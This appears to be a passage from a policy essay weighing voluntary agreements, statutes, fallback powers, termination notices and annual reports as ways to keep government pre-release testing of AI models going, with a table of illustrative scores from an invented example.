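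*Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses an economic model to reach a less one-sided conclusion. If companies can regulate themselves, the government saves on administration, but regulation comes later. A delay of a year or two may be tolerable in an industry that changes slowly, but several generations of AI models could come out in that time.

Senate talks on an AI safety law were at a standstill on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord with executives. Everett and Gold reported the standstill early that morning, before the signing, so the accord can't have caused it unless senators knew the accord was coming and slowed down. Senator Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that Trump considered existing powers adequate, so a new law was already unlikely to pass.

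There is also evidence that voluntary schemes prepare the way for binding rules. The White House called the 2023 pledge a bridge to government action, and Biden's order made some reporting compulsory about three months later. Companies published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and within months California law required large developers to publish them. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects something similar from Trump's June order. It argues that a voluntary framework with broad participation tends to become the standard everyone has to meet, so companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The accord also leaves room for later legislation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

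These examples mostly concern documents and reporting. Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. Government testing before release has not made the same progress. It has been voluntary in the United States since 2024, and Congress hasn't made it compulsory. Britain has perhaps the best voluntary testing programme but, despite a manifesto promise, no law requiring testing. The programme may have made a law seem less urgent, or ministers may have had other reasons to wait. The record so far supports the bridge argument much better for disclosure than for access.

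### Mixed designs

A legislature can take a middle course between a voluntary system and a compulsory one by giving the testing body a permanent place in law and leaving the depth of testing to negotiation. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in February 2026, takes this approach. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, it would write CAISI into law, have experts develop voluntary standards, and expand the government's authority to hire technical specialists. The hiring authority would help with one of CAISI's main weaknesses, but the voluntary standards would not stop a company from withdrawing from testing.

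With a fallback power, officials would negotiate first and use the law only if a developer refused or stopped delivering models. Access would then fall to what the law could compel rather than to zero. The table extends the invented example. It assumes that half the agreement's lapse rate comes from the government's side, that a legal footing for the testing body cuts that half from 0.2 to 0.05, and that the agreement and the fallback statute lapse independently.

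| Design | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Statute alone | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Agreement, with a testing body established by law | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Agreement, with the statute as a fallback | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The fallback design scores highest over all three periods, but the assumptions favor it. A government hostile to testing might both end the agreement and ignore the statute. Developers might also stop offering more than the law could compel, and the agreement's score would then drop from 0.8 towards 0.4 while it was still in force. Officials could reduce the second risk by keeping the testers separate from the people who punish companies, and by rarely using the statutory power.

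A government without a proportionate fallback may use a harsher measure, such as the June export controls on Anthropic. A power to require a few weeks of testing would have been milder and probably more informative.

Notice before termination is easier to arrange and less controversial. An agreement could require 90 days' warning from either side, with a shorter deadline for reporting a missed delivery, since a developer can stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. In the invented example, discovering a lapse after one month instead of six raises the agreement's five-year score, which accounts for the harm from late discovery, from 0.30 to 0.34. Notice also gives officials time to negotiate, find another tester or use a fallback power before the next release. A developer in a dispute with the government might ignore the clause, so it works best with a penalty.

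Outside testers could provide a backup if the agency loses capacity. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu proposes using government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have Defense Department contracts and secure facilities. Security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another layer of assessment would take time and resources. Each developer would also have to agree to share its model beyond the agency, unless a law required it.

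Yearly reports to the legislature are a slower remedy. If a lapse is equally likely at any time of year, it will go unreported for six months on average, about as long as it took for doubts about the Bletchley promises to become public. But a report can cover problems that a termination notice would not, such as vacant posts, falling budgets and tests that an agency was too short-staffed to run. Committees can read the classified parts in private, and they have some influence over funding. From an annual report on CAISI, Congress could have learned how many models CAISI tested in 2026, how many it had to turn away, and whether it had a permanent head.
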